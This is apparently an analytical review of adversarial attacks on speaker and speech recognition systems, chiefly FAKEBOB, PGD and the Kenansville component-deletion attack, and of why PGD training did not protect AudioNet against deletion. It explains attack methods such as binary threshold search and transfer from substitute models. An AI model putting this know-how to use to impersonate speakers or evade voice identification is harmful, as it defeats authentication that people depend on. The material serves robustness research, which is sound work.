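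In one case from the same study, gradients did mislead the attacker. Chen and colleagues placed AAC audio compression at a constant bit rate in front of the i-vector system. Exact gradients cannot pass through the compression, so the team approximated them as if the compression left the recording unchanged. With these approximate gradients, PGD was no more effective than when it ignored the compression. Querying the whole system, including the compression, let FAKEBOB cut accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1%.

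An AudioNet model trained on PGD examples with a rounding step built in gives a weaker hint of the same problem. Its accuracy was about ten points higher than that of the plain PGD-trained model under 100-step PGD, but nearly six points lower under FAKEBOB, at 79.84%. Part of the apparent gain against PGD may have come from poor gradients. However, the evidence is mixed, because accuracy did not show the same drop under SirenAttack.

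### Limits of the result

One reason for caution is that the 2019 experiments allowed 1,000 iterations, and difficult recordings can take many more. Against the median-filtered GMM system, the attack reached 90% success within 250 iterations but needed a limit of 15,000 to break most of the rest. A longer attack might also find some of the 918 or more perturbations that FAKEBOB missed on AudioNet.

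With better gradient estimates, FAKEBOB would behave more like a white-box attack, and accuracy under it could fall from 85.63% toward the 47% to 54% measured under PGD. Accuracy under PGD is therefore a safer guide to protection against a patient attacker. It is unknown how many queries FAKEBOB would need to estimate gradients that well. A service could limit or monitor queries, but Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread them over time.

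The budget is probably a more serious limitation. Even without a defence, halving FAKEBOB's budget from 0.002 to 0.001 lowered its success rate on the i-vector system from 99% to 41%. The AudioNet experiments do not show what happens when the attacker uses a larger budget than the developer trained for. On another speaker model, Joshi and colleagues found that most of the protection disappeared under a gradient attack with ten times the training budget. FAKEBOB's over-the-air attacks used a budget 25 times the one in the AudioNet tests, so the 85.63% figure is weak evidence about recordings played through a loudspeaker.

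Testing only untargeted attacks is less of a limitation for closed-set identification. Every successful impersonation of a chosen speaker is also a successful untargeted attack, because the system has named the wrong person. So if no change within the budget causes an error, no change within it can impersonate a chosen speaker.

The same reasoning does not extend to verification, where an impostor tries to push a score above a threshold and the relevant measure is how often the system accepts the wrong person. AudioNet had no threshold and only recognised speakers from its training data. PGD training may have made it better at telling known speakers apart under attack without making its comparisons of unfamiliar voices equally robust.

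Chen and colleagues expected similar results on the other tasks, based on FAKEBOB's performance on all three in 2019. But those systems had no adversarial training, and the attack succeeded nearly every time on all of them, so the tasks could still differ greatly in how hard they are to defend.

*Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports a new run of FAKEBOB's targeted impersonation attack against five speaker verification systems, with 50 trials on each. The attack succeeded in 43, 43, 32, 29 and 34 trials, or 58% to 86% of the time, so it remains a practical concern. These trials were a baseline for a newer attack, so they do not show how much adversarial training would reduce the success rates.

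### Attackers who see only decisions or use a substitute model

FAKEBOB and SirenAttack need scores, which some services do not provide. Occam, a 2021 attack on commercial speech platforms, needs only the system's final decisions. Chen and colleagues left it out of their AudioNet tests because its code was not public and it was hard to reproduce, so their results do not show how well PGD training resists it.

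A white-box attacker could in principle find any perturbation that an attacker with less information can find. If a decision-only attack stays within the budget of 0.002, the protection should therefore carry over, as with FAKEBOB. But many such attacks, including the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, have no fixed budget, so accuracy would be as poor a measure of protection as it was for CW2. A better measure is how large the perturbation still is after a given number of queries.

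An attacker can also make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them also working on the target. In 2019, Chen and colleagues used examples made on their own GMM system to attack Microsoft Azure's open-set identification service, which returned a decision and a rough confidence level but no scores. With a budget of 0.05, Azure identified 26% of the examples as the intended speaker and accepted 41% as some enrolled speaker. Doubling the budget raised these rates to 34% and 57%, but the SNR fell from 6.8 to 2.2 dB, where the speech has only about 1.7 times as much power as the change.

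Examples transferred more easily between similar models. With a budget of 0.05, examples made on one i-vector system always fooled several others that differed in only one setting, such as the frame length or the type of acoustic feature, but only 5% of them fooled a GMM system. Greater confidence also helped. Raising κ to 4.5 brought the success rate to 100% in one test between two i-vector systems.

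Attacks published after the AudioNet experiments have made substitute models more useful. QFA2SR (2023) is a transfer attack on speaker recognition that generates its examples without querying the target system. In parrot training (2024), the attacker generates synthetic speech from a short sample of the target speaker's voice and trains substitute models on that speech.

How much PGD training helps again probably depends on the size of the change. A transferred example within the training budget is also in S, and the attacker chose it without seeing the target's gradients, so it should do no more damage than a good white-box attack. The transfers to Azure used budgets 25 and 50 times as large as 0.002, and PGD training at 0.002 offers no assurance against changes of that size.

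## How does Kenansville fool a voice system by removing parts of the sound?

Kenansville splits a recording into simple components, deletes the weakest ones and puts the rest back together. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack, which is named after a result in which a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of the words "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

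Abdullah and colleagues hypothesize that voice systems depend on parts of the sound that people do not need in order to understand speech. The attack is untargeted. In the 2019 preprint, the attacker is a dissident trying to stop a government from transcribing phone calls and identifying the callers automatically. The revised version, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021, leaves out the surveillance scenario and adds the claim that the attack can work without querying the target.

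### Splitting the sound and deleting the weakest parts

The first version of the attack uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). This describes a recording of N samples as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the length of the recording. The coefficient of the wave with k cycles is

fₖ = Σₙ xₙ · exp(−2πj·k·n/N), for n = 0, …, N − 1

where xₙ is sample n and j is √−1. The magnitude of this complex number gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's position in time. The transform loses no information, so its inverse recovers the recording exactly. If the attacker sets a coefficient to zero before inverting, the recording comes back without that wave.

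Kenansville sets a coefficient to zero if its magnitude is below a threshold, so it can remove weak components at any frequency while keeping the strong ones. A low-pass filter removes everything above a certain frequency, however strong it is.

Suppose a recording is the sum of four cosines at different frequencies, with amplitudes of 1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. A cosine of amplitude a has a power of a²/2, so the total power is 0.54645. The change to the recording is the sum of the deleted cosines, and its power is the sum of their powers. The table gives the threshold as a fraction of the largest amplitude.

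| Threshold | Deleted amplitudes | Power of the change | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.00020 | 34.4 dB |
| 8% | 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.00145 | 25.8 dB |
| 32% | 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.04645 | 10.7 dB |

The original has about 2,700 times as much power as the change at 4%, but only 12 times as much at 32%. Real speech has thousands of components, and many weak ones can add up to a considerable change.

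Such deletions matter partly because common acoustic features use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Cutting that energy to a hundredth lowers its natural logarithm by 4.6, whether the band was loud or faint. Cutting a faint band can therefore change the features as much as cutting a loud one, even if a listener barely notices the loss.

The second version uses singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which derives the components from the recording itself. In its standard form, SSA slides a window along the waveform one sample at a time and collects the overlapping excerpts. It then computes a set of patterns, called eigenvectors, whose weighted sums reproduce every excerpt. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the signal's variation that pattern accounts for.

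The attacker drops the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues, rebuilds the excerpts from the remaining patterns and averages the excerpts where they overlap. Engineers use the same procedure to remove noise. A pattern can contain several frequencies, and other patterns may contain the same ones, so dropping a pattern does not necessarily remove any frequency completely.

### Finding the smallest deletion that works

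The attacker looks for the lowest threshold that makes the system give a wrong answer, because if the threshold is too high, people can't understand the speech either.

Deleting one more frequency component before each query could take thousands of queries, because one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second has about 8,000 distinct frequencies. A binary search, which halves the remaining range after each answer, needs only about 13. Abdullah and colleagues stopped their search after at most 15 queries.

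In the cosine example, suppose the system makes an error once the two weakest cosines are removed. The attacker tries thresholds of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and each causes an error. At 3.1%, only the weakest cosine is removed and the system gives the right answer, so the attacker raises the threshold. The system is still right at 4.7% but makes an error at 5.5%. After these seven queries, the attacker knows that the lowest threshold that causes an error is between 4.7% and 5.5%.

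FAKEBOB needs thousands of queries because it has to find a suitable change for every sample, while Kenansville only has to find one threshold.

The search assumes that once a deletion causes an error, any larger deletion will too, but a neural network might misidentify a voice at a threshold of 5%, identify it correctly at 10% and fail again at 20%. The search would still find a threshold that works, but perhaps not the lowest one. Abdullah and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis to future work.

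*SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), lists Kenansville as a "no-box" attack, meaning that the attacker needs no knowledge of the system, not even of the task its developers trained it for. The label describes only the attacker's knowledge, not the number of queries, which the same entry gives as 15.

They also write that signal-processing attacks can guarantee success on any recording, whereas a gradient search may get stuck. As with CW2, this guarantee means little without a limit on how much the attack can change the recording, because deleting every component leaves silence.

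### Tests on speech recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues tested six speech recognisers. The three commercial ones were Google's standard model, Google's model for phone calls and Facebook's Wit. The others were open-source versions of DeepSpeech-1 and DeepSpeech-2, which are neural networks, and CMU Sphinx, an older system that relies mainly on other statistical methods.

The first test used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and covered all the recognisers except DeepSpeech-2. Both versions of the attack made every recogniser fail on at least 85% of the words while staying within the team's distortion limit for intelligibility. The SSA version needed less distortion, and accuracy fell to 50% or lower on all five systems before the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per sample, reached 0.01. DeepSpeech-1 was among the easiest to fool. Google's phone model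 took more distortion to fool than its standard one, which the team attributed to training on noisy calls.

Testing on single words favours the attacker. According to the survey, the context in a sentence helps a recogniser tell apart words like "flour" and "flower". A recogniser that fails on an isolated word might still get it right in a sentence.

Two simpler attacks did much worse. White noise fooled Google's recogniser on 35% of 100 single-word recordings and left the audio with an average PESQ score of 1.06, which indicates very poor quality. Setting every sample of one speech sound to the loudest value in the recording fooled Google's standard model 43% of the time, and the resulting spike was easy to hear. What an attack changes therefore seems to matter, although these tests did not control for the amount of distortion.

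In the second test, the team altered phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, one at a time. They used ten sentences from each of 24 speakers in TIMIT, a standard collection of American English speech. They altered about 7,600 phonemes in all and checked whether the recogniser still transcribed each word correctly.

On every recogniser, vowels were more sensitive to the Fourier version of the attack than other phonemes were. Abdullah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that recognisers overfit to vowels, which are common and have a regular structure of strong frequencies called formants. The threshold may also contribute if it is relative to the strongest component, as it was when the team trained small models on Kenansville audio. A vowel has a few very strong frequencies, so such a threshold would delete many of its weaker ones. It would delete fewer from a sound like "s",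 which has many frequencies of similar strength.

All phonemes were about equally sensitive to the SSA version. The team attributes this partly to SSA mixing frequencies within one pattern and partly to the recognisers using the Fourier transform to compute features.

The researchers compared DeepSpeech-2's internal activations for original and altered words to see where the attack takes effect. The relative change was largest in the early convolutional layers, which extract features from the sound, and much smaller in the later recurrent layers, which use context. They concluded that the convolutional layers are the main source of the vulnerability. But early layers also follow the input most closely, so a large change there does not by itself show that they cause the error.

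### Speaker identification and phone calls

The original evidence on speaker recognition is much more limited. Abdullah and colleagues trained Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service on seven sentences from each of 20 TIMIT speakers, then attacked each speaker's remaining three sentences. They altered one phoneme per sentence and counted a success when Azure named a different speaker than it had for the unaltered sentence. Vowels were again the most vulnerable. They estimated that an attacker would need to alter about one phoneme in every eight words for a high chance of success.

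According to the survey, an attack on a processing stage shared by speech and speaker recognition will work against both. But the two tasks use the features from that stage differently, so the 1,000-word test is only indirect evidence about speaker recognition. The Azure test covered one service and a small group of voices.

Abdullah and colleagues also sent successful attack recordings through a mobile network to an iPhone and ran the received audio through the recognisers again. Many recordings still caused errors, and those made with the Fourier version did so more often than those made with SSA. Compression and lost data during a call can cause errors on their own, so these results do not isolate the effect of the attack.

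Neither version was better in every test:

| Test | Fourier version | SSA version |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | Needed more distortion | Needed less distortion |
| One phoneme in a sentence | Vowels most sensitive | All phonemes about equally sensitive |
| Azure speaker identification | Lower thresholds for most phonemes | Higher success rate |
| After a mobile call | More attacks still worked | Fewer attacks still worked |

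The two versions' thresholds are hard to compare because one deletes frequencies and the other deletes patterns. Abdullah and colleagues recommend the Fourier version on vowels for fooling a speech recogniser over the phone, and the SSA version for evading speaker identification. The survey lists both versions as a single attack, Kenansville.

### The GSM line as a limit on distortion

The claim that the altered speech stays intelligible rests partly on a comparison with ordinary phone calls. GSM, the standard for second-generation mobile networks, uses a codec to compress speech before transmission. Abdullah and colleagues measured the average mean squared error (MSE) that this codec introduces and treated any attack audio with a higher MSE as incomprehensible and therefore a failure.

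They call this limit extremely conservative because people often understand phone calls with a higher MSE. If so, the limit understates the attack's success by rejecting some recordings that listeners would understand. MSE is a poor measure of what people hear, so the limit could also accept unintelligible recordings.

Mean squared error (MSE) can be a poor measure of how much a change affects what listeners hear. Reversing the sign of every sample leaves the recording sounding the same but changes each sample by twice its original value, so the MSE is four times the power of the speech. Replacing the recording with silence gives an MSE equal to that power, so silence counts as the smaller distortion. A codec can also shift the waveform in ways that raise the MSE without making the words harder to understand. An attack with a lower MSE than the codec may therefore damage the speech more.

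MSE also depends on volume. Halving the volume of both the original and the altered recording cuts the MSE to a quarter, although the same components are missing. On a scale from −1 to 1, speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 has a power of 0.01, so an MSE of 0.01 equals the error from replacing the recording with silence. For speech with three times that amplitude, the same MSE corresponds to an SNR of about 9.5 dB. Abdullah and colleagues heard no drop in quality at an MSE of 0.01 in their own listening checks, but that result may not hold for quieter recordings.

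The paper also overstates the attack's advantage in one comparison. In the phoneme test, the SSA version had an average MSE of 0.0067, compared with 0.0181 for a call over LTE, a newer mobile network. The paper describes the attack's MSE as an order of magnitude lower, but it is lower by a factor of 2.7.

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues reject the L2 norm as a measure of intelligibility, because human hearing is not linear and jarring audio can have a small norm. MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of samples, so the same objection applies to the GSM line. The revised Kenansville paper still uses the GSM line.

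### The listening study

A listening test provides more direct evidence. Abdullah and colleagues recruited 89 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 61 after excluding 23 who did not finish and five who took part twice. Each participant received an automated phone call with about a minute of recorded conversation and transcribed it without knowing that the team had altered parts of it. A transcription counted as accurate only if its phonemes matched the original exactly.

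Mean accuracy was 0.98 for the unaltered speech and 0.90 for the altered speech. A paired t-test gave p = 0.024, above the 0.01 significance level the team had chosen when planning the sample size, so they reported no significant difference. They concluded that the alterations did not hinder comprehension. The 2021 abstract of *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* still reports no significant difference in how people perceived normal and altered audio.

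A non-significant result does not show that two conditions are equal, and this result would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05. The reported figures are consistent with 60 of the 61 people transcribing the unaltered speech accurately and 55 transcribing the altered speech accurately. Five people would then have failed only on the altered speech, and nobody only on the unaltered speech. This pattern reproduces the reported test statistic of 2.315 and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 percentage points for the loss of accuracy.

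The t-test is only approximate with so few people affected. An exact sign test on the same pattern gives p = 0.06, so the evidence that the attack reduced comprehension is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. However, the study was too small to rule out a considerable loss. To show that the two conditions were practically equal, the team would have had to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the true loss was probably smaller.

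The study's sample-size calculation probably contains an error. It gives 51 people as enough to detect an effect size of 0.05. If effect size is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, about 50 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.5, but an effect of 0.05 would require more than 4,600. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. For the altered male voice, 56 of 61 transcriptions were accurate, and for the altered female voice, all 61 were, but these rates do not average to 0.90.

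The study measured whether people understood the words. It did not test whether they noticed a change in quality, which matters for the 2021 paper's claim that the alterations are imperceptible. It also did not test whether they could still recognise the speaker, which matters more for an attack on speaker identification. According to the survey, listening studies in this field generally ignore differences in age, first language, hearing, equipment and background noise.

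### Does the attack work without queries?

In the revised paper, Abdullah and colleagues describe Kenansville as the first black-box attack on voice systems that needs no queries to the target. The attacker would create examples on a system they can access and rely on them to fool the target too. For the SSA version of the attack, the preprint lists the probability of this transfer between every pair of five recognisers. Examples made on Google's phone model have an 87% probability of transferring to DeepSpeech-1 and a 42% probability of transferring to Sphinx. Examples made on DeepSpeech-1 have only a 3% probability of transferring to Google's phone model.

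The team calculated these percentages without submitting the examples to the second recogniser. They took all the successful examples for the second system and averaged their MSE. They then counted how many examples from the first system had an MSE at least that high:

P(f → g) = share of the examples made on f whose MSE is at least the average MSE of the examples made on g

The 42% is therefore the share of examples made on Google's phone model that were at least as distorted as the average successful example against Sphinx. Sphinx did not necessarily make an error on 42% of them. Two examples with the same MSE can lack different components, and Sphinx might depend on only some of those components.

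The formula can give too low a figure as well as too high a one, as applying it to a single recogniser shows. Every example made on Sphinx fools Sphinx, so the team's table gives 100%. But the formula gives the share of these examples with an MSE at or above their average, which can be 100% only if they all have the same MSE. The revised paper keeps the formula.

Deleting more of the sound plausibly fools more systems, since no recogniser could transcribe silence. An attacker who cannot query the target could therefore delete extra sound to make success more likely, though this would reduce audio quality. The transfer table does not show how much extra deletion would be needed.

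The survey contrasts this supposed transfer with tests of gradient attacks, in which Abdullah and colleagues did submit the examples to other models. They made 17,243 examples with an attack by Carlini and Wagner and 239,968 with PGD, all on DeepSpeech models. None produced the intended sentence on separately trained copies of the same model. But those attacks succeeded only if the model produced a sentence chosen by the attacker, while Kenansville succeeds if it causes any error. When the target was instead the model's second most likely transcript, 40% of the high-confidence examples transferred.

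Another experiment in the preprint provides better evidence that the attack can work without queries. Abdullah and colleagues deleted half of the components in a single phoneme about 31 milliseconds long, without adjusting the deletion to any recogniser. They compared the transcripts of the original and altered sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 if both contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

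With the Fourier version, the average similarity was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for DeepSpeech-1, 0.7 for DeepSpeech-2 and 0.78 for Google's standard model. In an example on Abdullah and colleagues' demonstration page, "the emperor had a mean temper" was transcribed as "syempre Hanuman Temple".

The team inferred that one altered phoneme makes Wit mistranscribe about seven of the next ten words, and Google's standard model about two. Cosine similarity cannot support such exact counts. If a recogniser drops five of a sentence's ten different words and transcribes the rest correctly, the similarity is still 0.71. The measure also ignores word order, so it does not show whether the errors come after the altered phoneme. The scores do show that a brief deletion, chosen without feedback from the target, can disrupt a whole sentence, and that its effect varies widely between recognisers.

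## Why does robustness to gradient attacks not carry over to Kenansville?

PGD training made no difference to AudioNet's accuracy under Kenansville, which Chen and colleagues measured at 0.03% (one correct answer in 2,887 recordings) for both the ordinary and the PGD-trained model. The most likely reason is that Kenansville changes a recording far more than the training examples did. However, accuracy is a poor measure here because the attack can keep deleting sound until it succeeds. Training may have made the attack harder without changing the accuracy, but the researchers did not report how much sound it had to delete for each model.

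### Signal processing versus optimisation

Chen and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because Kenansville is a signal-processing attack and the training examples came from PGD, an optimisation attack. This distinction describes how the attacks work, but the model receives only the finished waveform. If following gradients and deleting components led to the same waveform, the model would produce the same output in both cases.

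A difference in search method is not enough to explain why robustness to gradient attacks does not carry over to Kenansville. SirenAttack searches quite differently from PGD, without using or estimating gradients, yet PGD training protected AudioNet well against it. The difference is also less sharp than it sounds, since Kenansville itself uses a binary search to find the smallest deletion that works.

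Kenansville removes sound from the recording, while PGD adds a small signal to it. Kenansville also makes larger changes than PGD, and the test put no limit on the distortion. Any of these differences could help to explain the 0.03%.

The result covers only the version of Kenansville that uses singular spectrum analysis (SSA). Chen and colleagues left out the Fourier version because an earlier survey had found it much less effective. They allowed up to 30 search steps per recording, which was enough for the search to converge in their experiments.

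### The size of the change

Chen and colleagues reported Kenansville's distortion only for ivector-PLDA, their undefended statistical model. The table's last column shows the average margin by which the highest-scoring wrong speaker beat the true speaker.

| Attack on ivector-PLDA | SNR (dB) | PESQ | Wrong speaker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 31.29 | 2.70 | 67.10 |
| FAKEBOB | 31.40 | 2.71 | 0.10 |
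| CW2, κ = 2 | 51.42 | 4.19 | 2.87 |
| Kenansville | 8.73 | 1.87 | 2.82 |

At an SNR of 8.73 dB, Kenansville's change had about 13% of the power of the speech, compared with less than 0.1% for PGD's. In root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, Kenansville's change was about 13 times as large as PGD's.

The gap is even wider for the largest change to any single sample, which is what the training budget limits. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.07, the sound discarded at 8.73 dB has an RMS amplitude of about 0.026. If that sound resembles noise, its peak in a recording of AudioNet's typical length is about 4.5 times that, or 0.12, which is nearly 60 times the budget of 0.002.

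By the same arithmetic, the training covered very little deletion. For every sample to stay within 0.002, the discarded sound could have an RMS amplitude of only about 0.00044, which corresponds to an SNR of 44 dB, or 0.004% of the power of the speech. The training budget was almost certainly 0.002, because that is the value in the example command for PGD training in *SpeakerGuard*, the software Chen, Zhao and colleagues released with the study.

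Joshi and colleagues found that protection against gradient attacks also fades once the change to the audio exceeds the training budget. Jati and colleagues varied the attacker's budget from 0.0005 to 0.005 and kept the training budget at 0.002. Accuracy generally fell as the attack grew, although PGD training remained the best of their defences throughout. A PGD attack that changed the audio as much as Kenansville does would probably also defeat the PGD-trained AudioNet, so the model's failure against Kenansville may have little to do with signal processing.

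The harm depends on the kind of distortion as well as its size. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to unattacked recordings at an SNR of 16 dB, ivector-PLDA still identified 89.2% of them. Filtering out frequencies above 4,500 Hz left its accuracy at 96.9%, and MP3 compression with a variable bit rate left it at 99.6%. MP3 compression discards sound that people are unlikely to notice, much as Kenansville is meant to do.

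These changes were mostly smaller than Kenansville's, and nobody adjusted them to make a particular recording fail. Kenansville's attacker raises the threshold for each recording until the system makes an error. An attacker who increased random noise in the same way would presumably also succeed on nearly every recording eventually, but the audio quality would be much worse.

A comparison with CW2 suggests that deletion is an inefficient way to fool ivector-PLDA. At κ = 2, CW2 gave the wrong speaker almost the same lead as Kenansville did, with an SNR of 51.42 dB. Kenansville's perturbation had about 136 times the amplitude. On this model at least, Kenansville seems to work mainly because the attacker can delete so much.

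### Removing sound and the effect on log features

Let d be the part of the recording x that Kenansville discards. The altered recording is x′ = x − d, so the perturbation is δ = −d. The attacker cannot change each sample freely, as a PGD attacker can within the perturbation budget. The recording determines the order in which components are removed, and the attacker chooses only how many to remove.

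In the Fourier version, the retained and discarded parts share no frequencies, so their powers add up to the power of the original. An SNR of 8.73 dB would then leave about 87% of the power in the recording. The powers add up only approximately for SSA, because its patterns can share frequencies.

Removing a faint sound can change log features much more than it changes the waveform. The energy of a band is proportional to the square of its amplitude a, so its natural logarithm changes by 2·ln(a′/a) when the amplitude changes from a to a′. For a single tone in a band, the effects are:

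| Change to the band | Amplitude before | Amplitude after | Largest change to a sample | Change in log energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud band made louder | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.002 | +0.04 |
| Faint band made louder | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | +2.2 |
| Faint band mostly removed | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −4.6 |
| Faint band almost silenced | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 | −9.2 |

All four changes fit within the training budget. Silencing the faint band changes the waveform half as much as making the band louder does, but changes the log energy four times as much. The logarithm falls without limit as the amplitude approaches zero, so removing the band can lower a feature a lot.

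A drop of 9.2 is probably rare in real speech. Because the system analyses sound in short frames, a loud tone spreads a little energy into neighbouring bands. If a tone of amplitude 0.1 leaves a residue 60 dB weaker in the faint band, the amplitude there cannot fall much below 0.0001, and the log energy drops by only about 4.6. SSA can also leave some of a band's sound behind in other patterns, and saving the recording as 16-bit audio adds a little rounding noise to every band.

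AudioNet probably takes the logarithm of its filter-bank energies. Chen and colleagues say only that it uses 32 filter-bank features, but they took the model from Jati and colleagues, whose version computes a log mel-spectrogram, a table of log filter-bank energies over time.

AudioNet also lacks a normalisation step that could reduce the effect. Ivector-PLDA subtracts each feature's average over the recording, which cancels most of the drop if Kenansville lowers a band's log energy by about the same amount in every frame. In AudioNet, the full drop reaches the model. AudioNet may therefore fail after a lighter deletion than ivector-PLDA does, but Chen and colleagues published no distortion figures to confirm this.

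PGD could in principle remove a frequency band almost completely while staying within the budget, but it may rarely do so. Its default step moves each sample by 0.0004, while reducing a band's amplitude to 0.00001 requires cancelling the original tone to within 0.00001. A less precise change leaves much more energy in the band. A change unrelated to the speech usually adds energy, so faint bands in PGD examples are likely to become louder. The model may have learned to tolerate this added energy without learning to tolerate the loss of a band.

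Such gaps in the training probably do not account for most of Kenansville's successes. The PGD-trained model withstood 100-step PGD on 53.83% of the test recordings. For light deletions to explain the 0.03%, PGD must have missed a harmful deletion within the budget in nearly all of those recordings. That is possible, since neither PGD nor the query-based attacks search specifically for deletions, but a simpler explanation is that Kenansville went outside the budget.

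The shape of a perturbation could still matter outside the budget. Deleting 13% of a recording's power may do more harm than adding unrelated noise of the same power, particularly if the deletion removes many faint frequency bands at once. Nobody has published that comparison for AudioNet.

### What accuracy can hide

The Kenansville attack stops only when the system makes a mistake or the search runs out of steps. Suppose the ordinary AudioNet fails once the attacker has deleted 0.1% of the signal's power (an SNR of 30 dB), and the PGD-trained model fails only at 10% (an SNR of 10 dB). The attack on the PGD-trained model would be far easier to hear, but accuracy would be close to zero for both models.

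CW2 also left both models at 0%, although the attacker needed a much larger change to fool the PGD-trained one. Chen and colleagues reported the SNR and PESQ of the CW2 examples for both AudioNet models, but reported neither for Kenansville. Their results therefore show that PGD training did not stop a Kenansville attacker who could delete as much as necessary, but leave open whether the attacker had to delete more to fool the PGD-trained model.

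How much PGD training could help depends on how much sound the attack must delete to fool the ordinary model. If the attack already needed deletions at about 9 dB, as it did against ivector-PLDA, those changes were far outside the training budget, and resistance to much smaller changes might make little difference. If the ordinary model failed at 45 dB, many of the successful deletions were small enough for PGD training to protect against, and the attacker probably had to delete more after training. Training could also have made the model less tolerant of missing sound, and accuracy would not reveal that either.

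Ivector-PLDA kept an accuracy of 8.0% under Kenansville, compared with AudioNet's 0.03%, but some of that 8.0% may be due to its having only ten speakers to choose from. The system may tend to give the same name to any badly damaged recording, in which case the attack will often fail on recordings of that speaker, who accounts for a tenth of the test set. With 251 speakers, one person accounts for only about 0.4%.

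The final SNR does not exactly measure the smallest harmful deletion either. On ivector-PLDA, Kenansville gave the wrong speaker an average score lead of 2.82, compared with 0.10 for FAKEBOB, which also stops once it succeeds. Kenansville went further past the decision boundary, possibly because dropping one more SSA pattern can change the scores abruptly, so a smaller deletion might have been enough for some recordings. This matters less when comparing two versions of AudioNet, if the search overshoots by a similar amount on both.

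Limiting distortion would make accuracy informative again. Kenansville's PESQ score of 1.87 raises doubts about whether people could still recognise the speaker in all of its examples. PESQ was not designed to measure speaker recognition, so listening tests would be a better basis for choosing the limit.

### Image studies of carry-over

Researchers in image recognition have examined more directly whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers against several kinds of perturbation over a broad range of sizes. Training against elastic deformation, which bends an image by shifting its pixels, sometimes gave little protection against other perturbations and sometimes made classifiers more vulnerable to them.

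They concluded that researchers need to test changes of many sizes to tell whether robustness carries over, because every model can look robust to very small changes and defenceless against very large ones. The Kenansville test is at the large extreme, since the attacker can make the change as large as necessary. The study therefore supports both concerns about the AudioNet result, that the kind of change can matter and that a single accuracy figure can hide a benefit.

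Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), proved that two kinds of robustness can conflict. They analysed a simple task in which a model predicts whether a label y is +1 or −1. The model receives one feature, x₀, that strongly indicates the label, and many other features whose order does not matter.

Suppose a model averages 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02·y and a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label cuts that to about 2%. The same shift barely affects a strong feature x₀ with a mean of y, so a model can resist small changes to every feature by relying on x₀.

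That model is vulnerable if the attacker can move features. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 positions, where the model may not recognise it. The model can avoid this by ignoring those positions and using the weak features, but small changes to every feature then defeat it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in their task.

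The proof supports the idea that the shape of a change matters, but it does not apply directly to Kenansville. Adversarial training should teach a speaker model to rely on strong components that a change of 0.002 can hardly affect. Kenansville deletes components in order from weakest to strongest. By this reasoning, PGD training should make light deletions less harmful, so the attacker should have to delete more.

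Studies of image models suggest the same. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) examined how these models respond to changes at different frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies to edges and fine detail. According to a summary in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), ordinary models were most sensitive to noise outside the low frequencies, while adversarially trained models were sensitive to low-frequency noise.

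The protection at high frequencies may extend to the removal of high-frequency content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reviews evidence that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise help against corruptions that affect high frequencies. It includes blur, which weakens edges instead of adding anything to the image. Robustness to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog and changes in contrast, is harder to obtain.

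Speech has a similar imbalance. Abdullah and colleagues note that most of its frequencies are between 300 and 3,000 Hz, so many of the weak components that Kenansville deletes first are probably above 3,000 Hz. If PGD training makes AudioNet depend less on them, the attacker has to delete stronger components. This would be a benefit, but accuracy under an unlimited attack would not show it.

The comparison with image classifiers may fail because of the logarithm. Chen and colleagues point out that image classifiers usually receive pixels directly, without a separate feature-extraction step. A faint component of an image therefore remains a small number in the model's input. In a log mel-spectrogram, removing a faint band can cause one of the largest changes in the input. PGD training may reduce AudioNet's dependence on faint bands, or the logarithm may keep them influential.

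Another experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that similar frequencies are not enough for robustness to carry over. They trained an image model on noise with the same overall frequency statistics as artificial fog. The model became more robust to changes along low-frequency directions, but its accuracy on foggy images fell. The trained model's accuracy was 90.9% on the lightest fog and 46.3% on the heaviest.

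They suggested that models can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies. Removing low frequencies also reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones. The fog result is the clearest support here for an explanation based on shape, since noise with the same frequency statistics as the fog gave no protection. Kenansville's deletions also have a structure that noise with the same spectrum lacks, because they cancel particular parts of a particular recording.

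### An experiment with matched distortion

The simplest missing measurement is the SNR of each successful Kenansville example on both AudioNet models. A lower SNR on the PGD-trained model would mean training had forced the attacker to delete more of the signal. Researchers could also plot accuracy after deletions at fixed SNRs, such as 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, to show where any protection begins and ends.

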